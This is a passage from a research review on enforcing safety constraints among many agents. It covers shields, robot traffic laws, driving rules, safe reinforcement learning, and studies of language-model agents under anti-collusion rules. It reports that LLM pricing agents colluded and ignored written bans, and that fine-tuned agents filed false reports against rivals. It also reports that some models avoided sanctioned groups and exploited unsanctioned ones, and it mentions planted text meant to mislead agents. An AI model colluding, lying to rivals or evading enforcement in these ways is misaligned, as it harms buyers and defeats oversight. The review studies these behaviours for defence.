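| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL, with the rule replaced by random numbers | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL, without the yes-or-no judgement | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| SMALL, without the hand-built observation summaries | 7.9 | 9.6 |

SMALL cut violations by about three quarters but also lowered reward by 7%. The result with random numbers shows that the rule's content mattered. Without the yes-or-no judgement, the agents became so cautious that they lost most of their reward.

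Wang and colleagues didn't compare SMALL with agents trained on a hand-coded cost, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using English. They also gave all agents a shared team reward, which removes any conflict of interest. The method still needs programmers to write the software that summarises each agent's observations. If a summary leaves out a hazard, the agent incurs no cost for running into it and may learn to do so.

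Stating constraints in plain language helps most when people know what they want to forbid. "Avoid the blue circles" is complete, but "Don't overfish" leaves a model to determine how many fish are too many, which the designer couldn't do.

### Learning rules from other agents

If some agents already behave well, inverse constraint learning can infer the rules from examples of their behaviour by looking for limits that would explain it. Examples from agents with different goals are particularly informative. If commuters, tourists and delivery drivers all avoid a short cut, a rule against using it is a more likely explanation than a shared dislike. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups unlabelled examples by the preferences they reveal, then looks for constraints that all the groups share.

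A more cautious approach forbids anything unfamiliar. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Lindner and colleagues that permits only mixtures of behaviour that the experts have shown. Suppose one boat catches 4 tonnes of cod a week and another catches 4 tonnes of herring. A newcomer may then catch 2 tonnes of each. The method sensibly forbids 3 tonnes of each, but it also forbids 1 tonne of each, because nobody has shown that a smaller catch is allowed. If a third boat stays in port, the method permits any catch of up to 4 tonnes in total.

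Constraints are harder to infer when the agents affect one another. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, note that earlier methods couldn't recover constraints that depend on several agents at once, such as keeping a safe distance. They assume that each observed agent did as well as it could, given the others' behaviour and the unknown constraint, and then solve for constraints that fit this assumption. The method labels a situation safe or unsafe only when there is enough evidence to decide, and leaves the rest undecided.

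The duopoly shows why some situations have to stay undecided. An observer who knows the firms' profit functions and sees both make 27 units can tell that some rule is limiting them, because each would earn more by making 40.5. But a cap of 27 per firm, a joint cap of 54 and a ban on outputs between 27 and just over 54 would all explain this. Seeing the firms make 40 and 14 would rule out the cap of 27 per firm and the ban. An observer who didn't know the profit functions couldn't even be sure that a rule existed.

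Several learners may each see only some of the demonstrations. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* lets them exchange information periodically, and proves that they come to agree on the rewards and constraints behind the behaviour.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents assume that most others follow a common set of norms and work out what those norms are. As an invented example, suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance of a norm against picking apples from nearly bare trees. A passing agent would leave the apples alone 20% of the time without the norm and 95% of the time with it. After three agents pass and leave the apples alone, the newcomer should put the chance of a norm at about 92%. If a fourth agent then takes an apple, the chance falls to about 43%.

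Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that groups can converge on shared norms this way even if their members start with different beliefs. Because the norms become common knowledge, most agents follow them, and newcomers can learn them quickly.

All these methods learn constraints from other agents' behaviour rather than from a rule-writer, so they need agents whose behaviour is worth copying. In a population of defectors, a newcomer would correctly infer that defection is allowed. A group can also converge on a pointless rule as easily as on a helpful one.

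### Exploiting a bad rule

Agents that profit from an action will look for ways around a ban on it. Suppose an authority caps output at 27 units per company. One of the two firms in the duopoly could register a second company and make 40.5 units across the two companies. Its profit would rise from 1,458 to 1,640, while its rival's would fall to 1,094, less than the 1,296 it earned with no rule. Software agents could do this even more easily, because an owner can start another copy at almost no cost. A joint cap of 54 units would close the loophole but, as shown earlier, would leave the firms to fight over their shares.

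Oesterle suggests randomised rules for situations where agents need to do different things but an authority has to treat them all alike. For instance, a motorway entrance could be open to each arriving car with 30% probability. But a driver who tries up to three times would get in 66% of the time. The authority could prevent this by making only one draw per car per day, but it would then have to identify every car, which an ordinary road closure doesn't require.

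An authority that learns its own rules can also exploit a badly chosen objective. In Oesterle's traffic experiment, the software guaranteed that at least one route stayed open. Without such a guarantee, an authority judged by the average duration of completed journeys could improve its score by stranding the drivers with the longest trips.

Oesterle and colleagues argue that rules should adapt because agents can exploit any fixed set of them. That seems right, but adaptive rules give agents a new reason to behave strategically, since their current actions affect what they will be allowed to do later. Neither the diplomats nor the drivers in these experiments tried to evade the rules or influence them. A better test would train self-interested agents against the learned rules until they stopped finding ways to gain, then measure everyone's welfare. Counting violations wouldn't be enough, because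 all three companies in the duopoly with the extra company stay within the cap.

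## Can constraints be enforced among large numbers of agents?

Even a well-chosen constraint can be hard to enforce in a large group, because whether one agent's action is safe may depend on what all the others do. Ten agents with five actions each have only 50 individual actions but 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. Their positions add many more combinations, so the table counts combinations of position and action for ten agents on a grid of 25 squares.

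| What a shield examines | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Each agent separately | 10 × 25 × 5 = 1,250 |
| Each pair of agents | 45 × 25² × 5² = 703,125 |
| All ten agents together | 25¹⁰ × 5¹⁰ ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁰ |

How hard it is to enforce a constraint among many agents depends on the type of constraint. A collision involves two agents, so checking pairs is enough to detect one, although an agent that swerves to avoid a second agent may hit a third. Whether a fleet stays under a cap on its total catch depends on every boat, but the authority needs to know only the total.

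### Centralised, factored and decentralised shields

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended shields from single agents to groups whose members may have competing goals. Their centralised shield monitors everyone at once:

1. The designer writes a safety rule in a formal language, such as "two agents are never in the same square", and supplies a rough model of the environment.
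2. A program works out from which situations the shield can keep the agents safe indefinitely.
3. At each step, the shield checks the joint action. If it is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises the agents it overrules.

In their example, a blue agent is in the square directly to the left of an orange agent in a corridor. Blue stays put and orange tries to move left into it. The shield makes orange stay too, and gives it a penalty of 1. But if the square to blue's left is free, the shield could move blue there and let orange advance, which also changes only one action. Changing as few actions as possible therefore doesn't determine which agent gives way, which matters to agents with competing goals.

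The computation needed to build a centralised shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues successfully tested a centralised shield on small problems, but *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that centralised shielding can fail with only two agents.

A factored shield divides the work among several shields. Each might guard one region of a map, and agents pass from one shield to the next as they move. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that each such shield covers its part of the state space regardless of the total number of agents. At the border between regions, a shield that has no information about the next region may block a safe move, so agents get stuck or take extra steps. Dynamic shields reduce this problem by merging when agents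 come close and splitting again when they separate. If all the agents gather in one place, though, the merged shield presumably has to handle the full joint problem again.

With decentralised shields, each agent has its own shield and needs no central controller while it acts, but some safe joint actions are lost. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. The choice could be whether to cross (1) or wait (0) at a bridge too weak to hold both agents. A centralised shield can allow the other three pairs. But if each agent may do only what is safe whatever the other does, neither may ever cross, even when the other is waiting.

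A less strict method by Melcer and colleagues starts from a joint action known to be safe and adds individual permissions as long as every resulting combination stays safe. On the bridge, it could let one agent cross or wait while the other always waits. Letting both cross at different times requires a further signal, such as a traffic light, that shows whose turn it is. Separate permissions exclude more safe joint actions as the group grows. If ten agents share the bridge, 11 joint actions are safe (all wait, or any one crosses while the others wait), but separate permissions can include at most two of them.

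*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* gets some of this flexibility back through promises. If the second agent's shield guarantees that the second agent will wait, the first agent's shield can let the first agent cross. A program checks each set of promises as a whole before the agents rely on it, and a learning algorithm then picks the set that gives the team the highest reward.

Members of a team don't mind which of them crosses, but two rival hauliers would each want the other to promise to wait. When agents have separate rewards, the learning algorithm also has no single score to maximise. So decentralising the constraint requires dividing the right to cross between the agents, much as replacing a joint cap of 54 units with two caps of 27 divides a market.

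### What does "scales linearly" cover?

Chatterji and Acar state that their method "scales only linearly with the number of agents". Each agent has its own shield, so 100 agents need ten times as many shields as ten agents. The claim holds if each shield does the same amount of work as more agents are added.

The amount of computation a shield needs depends on its rule program and on how many states and actions the program has to handle. Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that existing methods for solving such programs become computationally demanding as the numbers of states and actions grow. A rule such as "hunt the stag if another agent is next to it" also needs information about other agents. If each shield tracks every other agent, ten agents need 90 readings per step and 100 agents need 9,900. When the readings are uncertain, a shield may have to consider combinations of them. With yes-or-no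 readings, each shield has 512 possible combinations when there are ten agents and about 6 × 10²⁹ when there are 100, although a good solver can often avoid listing them all.

The guarantee also weakens as the group grows, because Chatterji and Acar's shields make unsafe steps rarer but don't eliminate them. If each agent obeys its rule with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the others, the chance that all of them obey in a given step is about 90% for ten agents and 37% for 100.

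The scaling test used two to five agents in the grid-world Stag Hunt. Shielded groups hunted more stags as they grew, but reward per agent tended to fall because the grid and its supply of stags and plants stayed the same size. Adding shields takes little extra effort in this design, but the experiments don't establish how well shielding works in a large group.

### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws for robots on an n-by-n grid avoid the joint calculation. The laws assume that n is even and that there are fewer than n robots.

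Under Traffic Law 1, all the robots follow a single loop through every square of the grid. Each robot moves one square at every step, so the spacing between them never changes and they can't collide, even though none can sense the others. But a journey on an n-by-n grid can take about n² steps. On a 100-by-100 grid, a robot needs 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it.

Under Traffic Law 2, robots can sense others one square away. Its one-way streets form a coarser grid laid over the original. Odd rows run right, even rows left, odd columns down and even columns up. Robots cross junctions in order of arrival, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. A robot may change direction only a few times before it enters the block that contains its target.

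Inside a block, the robot first waits slightly more than 2n time units in total so that earlier robots can finish. It then crosses to the far corner in a fixed number of steps, passing through its target on the way. Because every crossing takes the same time, a robot can't catch up with one that entered earlier.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that Law 2 prevents all collisions. The law adds at most 2n steps to a journey, plus a term that becomes negligible next to n on large grids. A robot with a distant target uses almost no extra energy. The proof requires that the number of robots grow no faster than roughly the square root of n.

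Traffic Law 5 handles more robots by making them all sweep back and forth across the grid. The table compares the laws on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid with a target 1,000 steps away.

| Law | Sensing | Number of robots | Approximate time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fewer than n | Up to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | Neighbouring squares | Up to roughly √n | 3,000 |
| 5 | None | Can grow in proportion to n, but below n | Up to 4,000 |

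These laws show that local rules can guarantee safety for a whole group. A robot under Law 2 needs no information about the number of other robots or their destinations, and a new robot can join without anyone reprogramming the rest. Shoham and Tennenholtz contrast this with giving each robot its own time slot, which lengthens journeys in proportion to the number of robots.

Local rules work so well here because robots can collide only with their neighbours. But in a Cournot market, every firm's output affects the price for all the others. Each firm can still check that it is within its own cap, but the right cap depends on the number of firms. To hold total output at 54, the cap has to be 27 each for two firms and 5.4 each for ten.

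The guarantees also depend on the robots obeying the laws. If a robot under Law 1 stops, the one behind can't sense the obstruction and runs into it. Law 2 lets a robot stop when the one in front isn't moving, so a breakdown on a street would probably cause a queue instead. But a robot could save up to about 2n steps by skipping the wait inside a block. If the robots had different owners, the designer would need some way to detect and punish skipping.

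### Keeping a safe distance on the road

The closest real-world counterpart is a proposed set of rules for driverless cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). They developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

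$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rule requires the rear car to brake at a rate of at least b_min and assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case. The last term is the front car's shortest stopping distance.

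Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The required distance is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

Each car needs to watch only the car ahead, so a lane of 100 cars needs 99 checks. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel, and turned the proven model into code while preserving the proof.

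Checking each pair of cars separately guarantees safety for the whole lane because a car that doesn't hit the one in front stops no faster than its brakes allow, which is what the car behind assumes. But if a single reckless driver hits a barrier, their car may stop much faster than b_max, and the car behind may then hit it despite having kept the required distance.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) offers less when only some drivers comply. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) proves that, under its version of the policy, a driver who complies won't be responsible for an accident, though they can still be in one. The paper also notes that when the model includes delays, two cars may calculate different times for when responsibility for an accident begins.

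#### Safe driving without courtesy

The distance rule doesn't require drivers to make room for a car joining from a motorway slip road. Suppose the cars on the motorway are each 5 metres long, with gaps of exactly 102.75 metres between them. A car of the same length joining at the same speed needs 102.75 metres both in front and behind, or a gap of 210.5 metres including its own length. To make room, a driver on the motorway would have to drop back by 107.75 metres, a delay of about 3.6 seconds.

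The distance rule doesn't require a driver on the motorway to make room for a joining car. *Algorithmic Ethics* interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving, and a driver who keeps a safe distance isn't being aggressive. If nobody makes room, the joining car has to stop at the end of the slip road. To pull out from a standstill, it needs a gap of about 159 metres behind it, by the same formula with v_f = 0, and the traffic behind has to slow down while it accelerates. Drivers who are sometimes on the motorway and sometimes on the slip road might all save time by making room, but each is better off if only the others do it.

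The rule can also make the road less efficient. With the values above, each car takes up 107.75 metres of road, so a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour. If every car were guaranteed to brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required distance would fall to 38.75 metres and the lane could carry about 2,470. Cautious assumptions prevent more collisions when brakes are poor or roads are wet, but they also make everyone wait longer to use the road. The designer has to make this trade-off when choosing the braking rates, because the formula takes them as given.

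### Safe learning in larger groups

Several recent methods train neural networks to act safely in groups, and some have worked with hundreds of simulated agents. In the main experiments below, the constrained agents share one reward or cost, so the results are about enforcing constraints and coordinating within a team.

| Method | Agents in training | Largest group tested | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
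| Def-MARL | Up to 16 | 512 | 99.5% of agents stayed safe |
| SS-MARL | 3 in the scaling test | 96 | Fewer than 5 collisions per agent |
| Team constraints (E2C) | 6 to 10 rovers | 10 | Collision costs about halved |
| Co2PO | 2 to 6 in the speed tasks | 6 | Met the budget in five of seven tasks |

Def-MARL has the strongest results. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) requires zero violations rather than a low average. Under this requirement, the usual Lagrangian method becomes unstable in training, because agents can't have fewer than zero violations and so the penalty weight can only rise.

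Def-MARL instead uses a ceiling z on the team's total cost J, where lower cost means better performance. If h(π) is the worst violation under policy π, with positive values meaning that some agent has broken the rule, the problem becomes

$$\min_z\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\max\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\}\le 0.$$

During training, the agents learn a policy for each of many ceilings. They concentrate on avoiding violations when the ceiling is generous and on lowering the cost when it is tight. When acting, each agent picks the lowest ceiling that it estimates to be safe. In theory, connected agents should then all adopt the highest ceiling any of them picked, but skipping this step made little difference in tests with three agents.

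Training still has to process the whole group together, and the researchers ran out of graphics-card memory above 16 agents. Acting is much easier to scale, because each agent uses only information from its surroundings. A policy trained with 8 agents kept 99.8% of agents safe throughout a run with 32 agents, 99.6% with 128 and 99.5% with 512. With 512 agents, two or three broke the rule in an average run. The researchers kept the density of agents constant, so they tested bigger groups but not more crowded ones.

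In a test with real drones, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals between them. They succeeded from all 16 starting positions by going through one at a time, and tests with seven drones also succeeded every time. The team was scored on how close the nearest drone was to each goal, so it didn't matter which drone went first. If each drone belonged to a different delivery company, every company would want its own drone to go first. A rule against collisions would keep the drones apart, but they might block the entrance.

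In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) also trained agents in small groups and tested them in larger ones. Each agent had to reach its own goal without collisions, using a network that can combine messages from any number of neighbours. After training with 3 agents, the method, SS-MARL, got every agent to its goal in more than 90% of runs with 96 agents. Agents averaged fewer than five collisions each, but the training limit in the main comparison was one per episode, so the limit may not have carried over to larger groups.

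In a separate test, SS-MARL trained directly with 9 agents succeeded in only 3% of runs. Du and colleagues gave agents more time in the scaling test (200 steps per run), which may explain some of the difference. The difference also suggests that training a small group and then enlarging it can work better than training a larger group from the start.

A different approach limits the group's total violations. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, compared a shared limit on collisions with separate limits for each agent. They also rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, because constrained agents sometimes learned to avoid collisions by standing still. With 6 to 10 simulated rovers, their methods performed about as well as unconstrained training at roughly half the collision cost. The shared limit worked better than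 separate ones as the number of rovers grew, but the team's future collisions also became harder to estimate, because the estimate depends on every agent's observations and actions.

Some of their other tasks added an adversary with no constraint, which learned to compete with a team of three. The two kinds of budget performed similarly in two of these three tasks. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), the shorter published version of the work, reports that the shared budget did best in one of two tasks. The team in these tasks has an opponent, but its members still share a reward. Self-interested agents would have a reason to use up a shared budget before the others could. For example, if six rovers are allowed 20 collisions in total, one rover could use all 20 to reach its goal faster.

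In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) gave each agent a network that predicts whether it is about to incur a safety cost. When the predicted risk is high, the agent warns the others through a shared board, where it posts its state, its intentions and whether it will yield. In four tasks where agents jointly controlled a simulated robot's limbs, Co2PO's best policies within the safety budget earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. But between 29% and 45% of Co2PO's evaluation episodes exceeded the budget, while none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did. In two harder navigation tasks, no method met the budget. Patel and Truong say they haven't yet tested how well Co2PO scales.

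They argue that many safety failures among cooperative agents come from poor coordination, not conflicting incentives, and the message board suits that problem. Rivals could misuse it. An agent that wants to go first could falsely announce that it won't yield, forcing the others to give way or risk a collision. A shield could still prevent the collision, but the agent that lied would get through first.

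## Do constraints work on language-model agents?

Most of the agents described so far choose from a short list of moves. A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, writes text, and acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Suppose two rival shops on the same online marketplace let such agents set their prices. Buyers would lose if the agents kept prices high together. A rule against this could act in four places.

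| Where the rule acts | Who controls it | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer | Makes some behaviour less likely, but rules nothing out |
| Written instructions | Mostly the shop | Nothing, because the agent can ignore them |
| Tool permissions | Whoever runs the agent's software, usually the shop | Blocks every tool call that the checking program recognises as forbidden |
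| The platform | The marketplace | Blocks or penalises what it can detect, for every agent that trades there |

A shop that profits from high prices has little reason to write the instruction or keep the tool check on. The developer can influence both agents only if both shops use its model. The platform is therefore the most dependable place for a rule when agents have different owners.

Tool checks most closely resemble the shields described earlier. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes several. Each AgentSpec rule specifies a trigger, a condition to test and a response, while ShieldAgent turns policy documents into a network of probabilistic rules, much as Chatterji and Acar's shields do. In a small test in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), no shielded agent reached the prohibited state, even when an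 attacker had planted text to mislead it. In a larger test with a scripted planner, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

### Penalties in training

*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (SEPO) acts on the model during training. It rewards a policy π according to

$$J(\pi)=u(\pi)-\lambda_e\,e(\pi)-\lambda_c\,c(\pi)-\lambda_x\,x(\pi).$$

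Here u is the agent's average payoff. Exploitability, e, is how much hostile opponents earn against the agent above a fair payoff. Collusion risk, c, is how often the agent joins a willing partner in harmful coordination. The externality cost, x, covers wider losses, such as negotiations that break down. The weights λ differ between games.

These are fixed penalties, which a large enough payoff can outweigh, so they aren't safety constraints as defined earlier. Also, the exploitability term protects the agent rather than the people its actions affect.

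The researchers trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B-it and Qwen 3.5-4B, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an auction, two negotiation games and a simple form of poker. The models first imitated scripted strategies and then trained with SEPO. The table shows exploitability in half of the ten combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | Original model | After imitation | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
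| Qwen, Prisoner's Dilemma | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Qwen, single-issue negotiation | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, poker | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, multi-issue negotiation | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, multi-issue negotiation | 0.78 | 1.72 | 2.03 |

SEPO made the model less exploitable than the original in five of the ten cases, more exploitable in four and no different in one. The main safety score is J itself, so it can rise because the agent earns more. In multi-issue negotiation, for example, Gemma's score rose from −0.32 to 2.19 as its payoff rose by 81%, even though it became slightly more exploitable.

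The only ablation tests how training compares attempts. The algorithm has the model play the same opponent several times, then reinforces whatever did better than the average attempt, so a penalty that is the same for every attempt has no effect. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, subtracting 2 from both still leaves them one point above and below their average. To fix this, SEPO compares attempts round by round. This lowered exploitability in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0.33 to 0.312, a difference within the reported variation of 0.02.

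The remedy also looks incomplete. The published algorithm still subtracts the same penalty from every attempt in a round, so the penalty should cancel there too. Elsewhere the paper says exploitability is computed separately for each attempt, which would solve the problem, and the software may do this. Either way, the researchers didn't train a model on payoff alone or drop one penalty at a time, so the results can't show that the penalties caused the improvements.

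### Written and enforced rules against collusion

*Institutional AI* compared a written rule with an enforced one. In each run, two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. Some firms had no rule, while others read a notice that prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them.

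A third group faced enforcement. Each round, a program checked public data for signs of coordination, such as each firm specialising in one product. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. A file called a governance graph listed the penalties and the ways a firm could return to good standing, and the program could take only those steps. It did not restrict the firms' production choices unless it suspended them.

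The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings, with 90 runs per condition.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings through frequent penalties. There were 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty.

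The constraint here is meant to break up cooperation, whereas the output cap turned a duopoly into a cartel. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because firms under enforcement also read a notice every round that advised them to diversify, and no group received these notices without fines. The program also checked for the same patterns that the final score measures, so firms that avoided fines would tend to score well whether or not buyers benefited.

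The score measures how firms divide production between them, not what buyers pay. *Institutional AI* set out to replicate an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output, and a unit cost a firm 40 or 50 to make. If the firms specialised in opposite products, 85 units of each would sell at 57.50. In the Cournot equilibrium, about 73 units of each would sell at 63.33. Buyers would pay less if the firms specialised, even though this counts as collusion, so a fine on specialising could raise prices.

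*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) directly measured the prices two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set over 300 rounds. One version of their instructions warned against undermining profitability, and another pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. On the index below, 0 is the competitive equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price. Each figure is the average of seven runs.

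| Intervention | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Written warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Extra seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The hidden damages reduced a firm's profit more when prices were further above the competitive level and when they stayed there longer. The agents saw only the lower profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator. Penalties can therefore work without notices, which *Institutional AI* couldn't show. The extra seller, which chose random prices near the old competitive level, had the largest effect. However, it changes the market instead of constraining the agents, and its row uses a lower competitive price as the benchmark.

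Written bans sometimes work. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, although the same model had ignored the ban in *Institutional AI*. The results may differ because a seller can obey by lowering its price, whereas a firm told not to divide a market still has to work out how much of each product to make. Keppo and colleagues also found that patient DeepSeek-R1 agents colluded less in larger groups. Pairs priced 22% above the competitive level, but groups of five priced only 3% above it.

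### When the mechanism exists only in the prompt

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario is structured as a simple two-player game. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model played against itself. The table shows how often the models chose the actions with the highest combined payoff for the two players. This measure leaves out everyone else the decision affects.

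| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 61% |

Cooperation also depended on how the games were presented. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of socially best choices by 10.6 percentage points on average. When models were given only the payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with no story, they defected about 91% of the time.

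Cobben and colleagues then described five mechanisms to six of the models: messages, contracts, penalties, side payments and a mediator that recommends an action to each player. All five raised the rate of socially best choices, by amounts ranging from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. But in the game of Chicken, contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Models often drove straight when told that the other player would swerve.

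GT-HarmBench only described its mechanisms in the prompt, and nothing enforced them. Its mediator may have succeeded because models follow recommendations, not because they understood how a mediator changes the game. In CoopEval, where software carried out the payments, contracts worked best.

### Agents that make and enforce the rules

The platform can also let the agents govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds. They could propose laws written as short programs and vote on them, and the software carried out every law that passed. Agents in the comparison groups could talk but not make laws. The study tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3, with 40 runs per condition.

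When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with lawmaking. This difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Under severe scarcity, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. The lake yielded at most 28 fish a round in that condition, but five agents needed 35, so no catch limit could feed everyone.

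Removing one member would have balanced supply and demand, and agents often proposed it, but they rarely passed such a law when its preview named the agent to be removed. Rehm tested this by putting one such law to repeated votes. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. An enforceable rule can help only if agents pass it, and their votes may depend on which effects the preview shows.

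In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had the designer set the rules but relied on agents to report violations. The agents competed in social media marketing, chatbot services or fishing, and all had written rules to follow. Half were versions of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B that the researchers had trained on unrelated bad advice or insecure code, and these broke the rules more often than the others.

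The simplest system removed any agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the badly trained agents filed false reports against rivals, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishing environment, the same agents reported mostly accurately, probably because a rival that overfishes harms every agent that uses the lake.

A more robust system gave each agent a reputation,

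$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)},$$

where v is its number of valid reports, f its number of false ones and k the severity of the penalty. With k = 3, a new agent's reputation falls from 2/3 to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. Reports from agents with a poor reputation count for less, and a small language model checks the evidence before anyone is removed. Across 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, this system came first or second of five in 11.

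Letting agents punish each other worked poorly in another experiment. Costly punishment raises people's final contributions in a public goods game by about 12 tokens, but in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) it lowered language models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Agents may also avoid enforcement when they can. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let them choose between a group with sanctions and one without. According to *PAVE* (2026), reasoning models consistently chose the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions and cooperated.

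*PAVE* also notes that none of the earlier studies it reviews tested what happens when enforcement stops partway through. Those studies therefore can't show whether enforcement moved agents to an equilibrium where they cooperate without it, or whether cooperation depended on enforcement continuing. Chatterji and Acar's experiments have the same gap.

### What carries over from small learners?

Designers of traditional multi-agent systems wrote rules in formal logic. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) explains that they could then prove that agents who followed the rules would never cause gridlock or exhaust a resource. A rule in ordinary words, such as "don't collude", covers cases its author never imagined, but it doesn't allow such a proof, and someone has to judge each case. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, the language model that judged violations agreed with a more expensive judge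 on 81% to 89% of agents. It missed real violations more often than it flagged false ones.

A list of forbidden actions is never complete when an agent can write anything. A marketplace could ban messages between rival sellers, but Garra's agents kept prices high even though they could communicate only through prices. A list of permitted actions is safer, but it also blocks useful actions that nobody thought to include.

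The guarantees from earlier sections still apply where an agent must turn its words into an action that the platform can measure. A fishery's software can reject any catch above 10 fish, however persuasively the agent asks for more. Most of the experiments here have this form, since the agents end by submitting a price, a quantity or one of two choices. These experiments provide much less evidence about agents that can browse the web, write programs and hire other agents.

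Language models have one advantage over small learners because they can read about a fine before they act, while small learners must be fined first. But the weak effect of the written ban in *Institutional AI* suggests that agents may still need to see someone enforce the rule.

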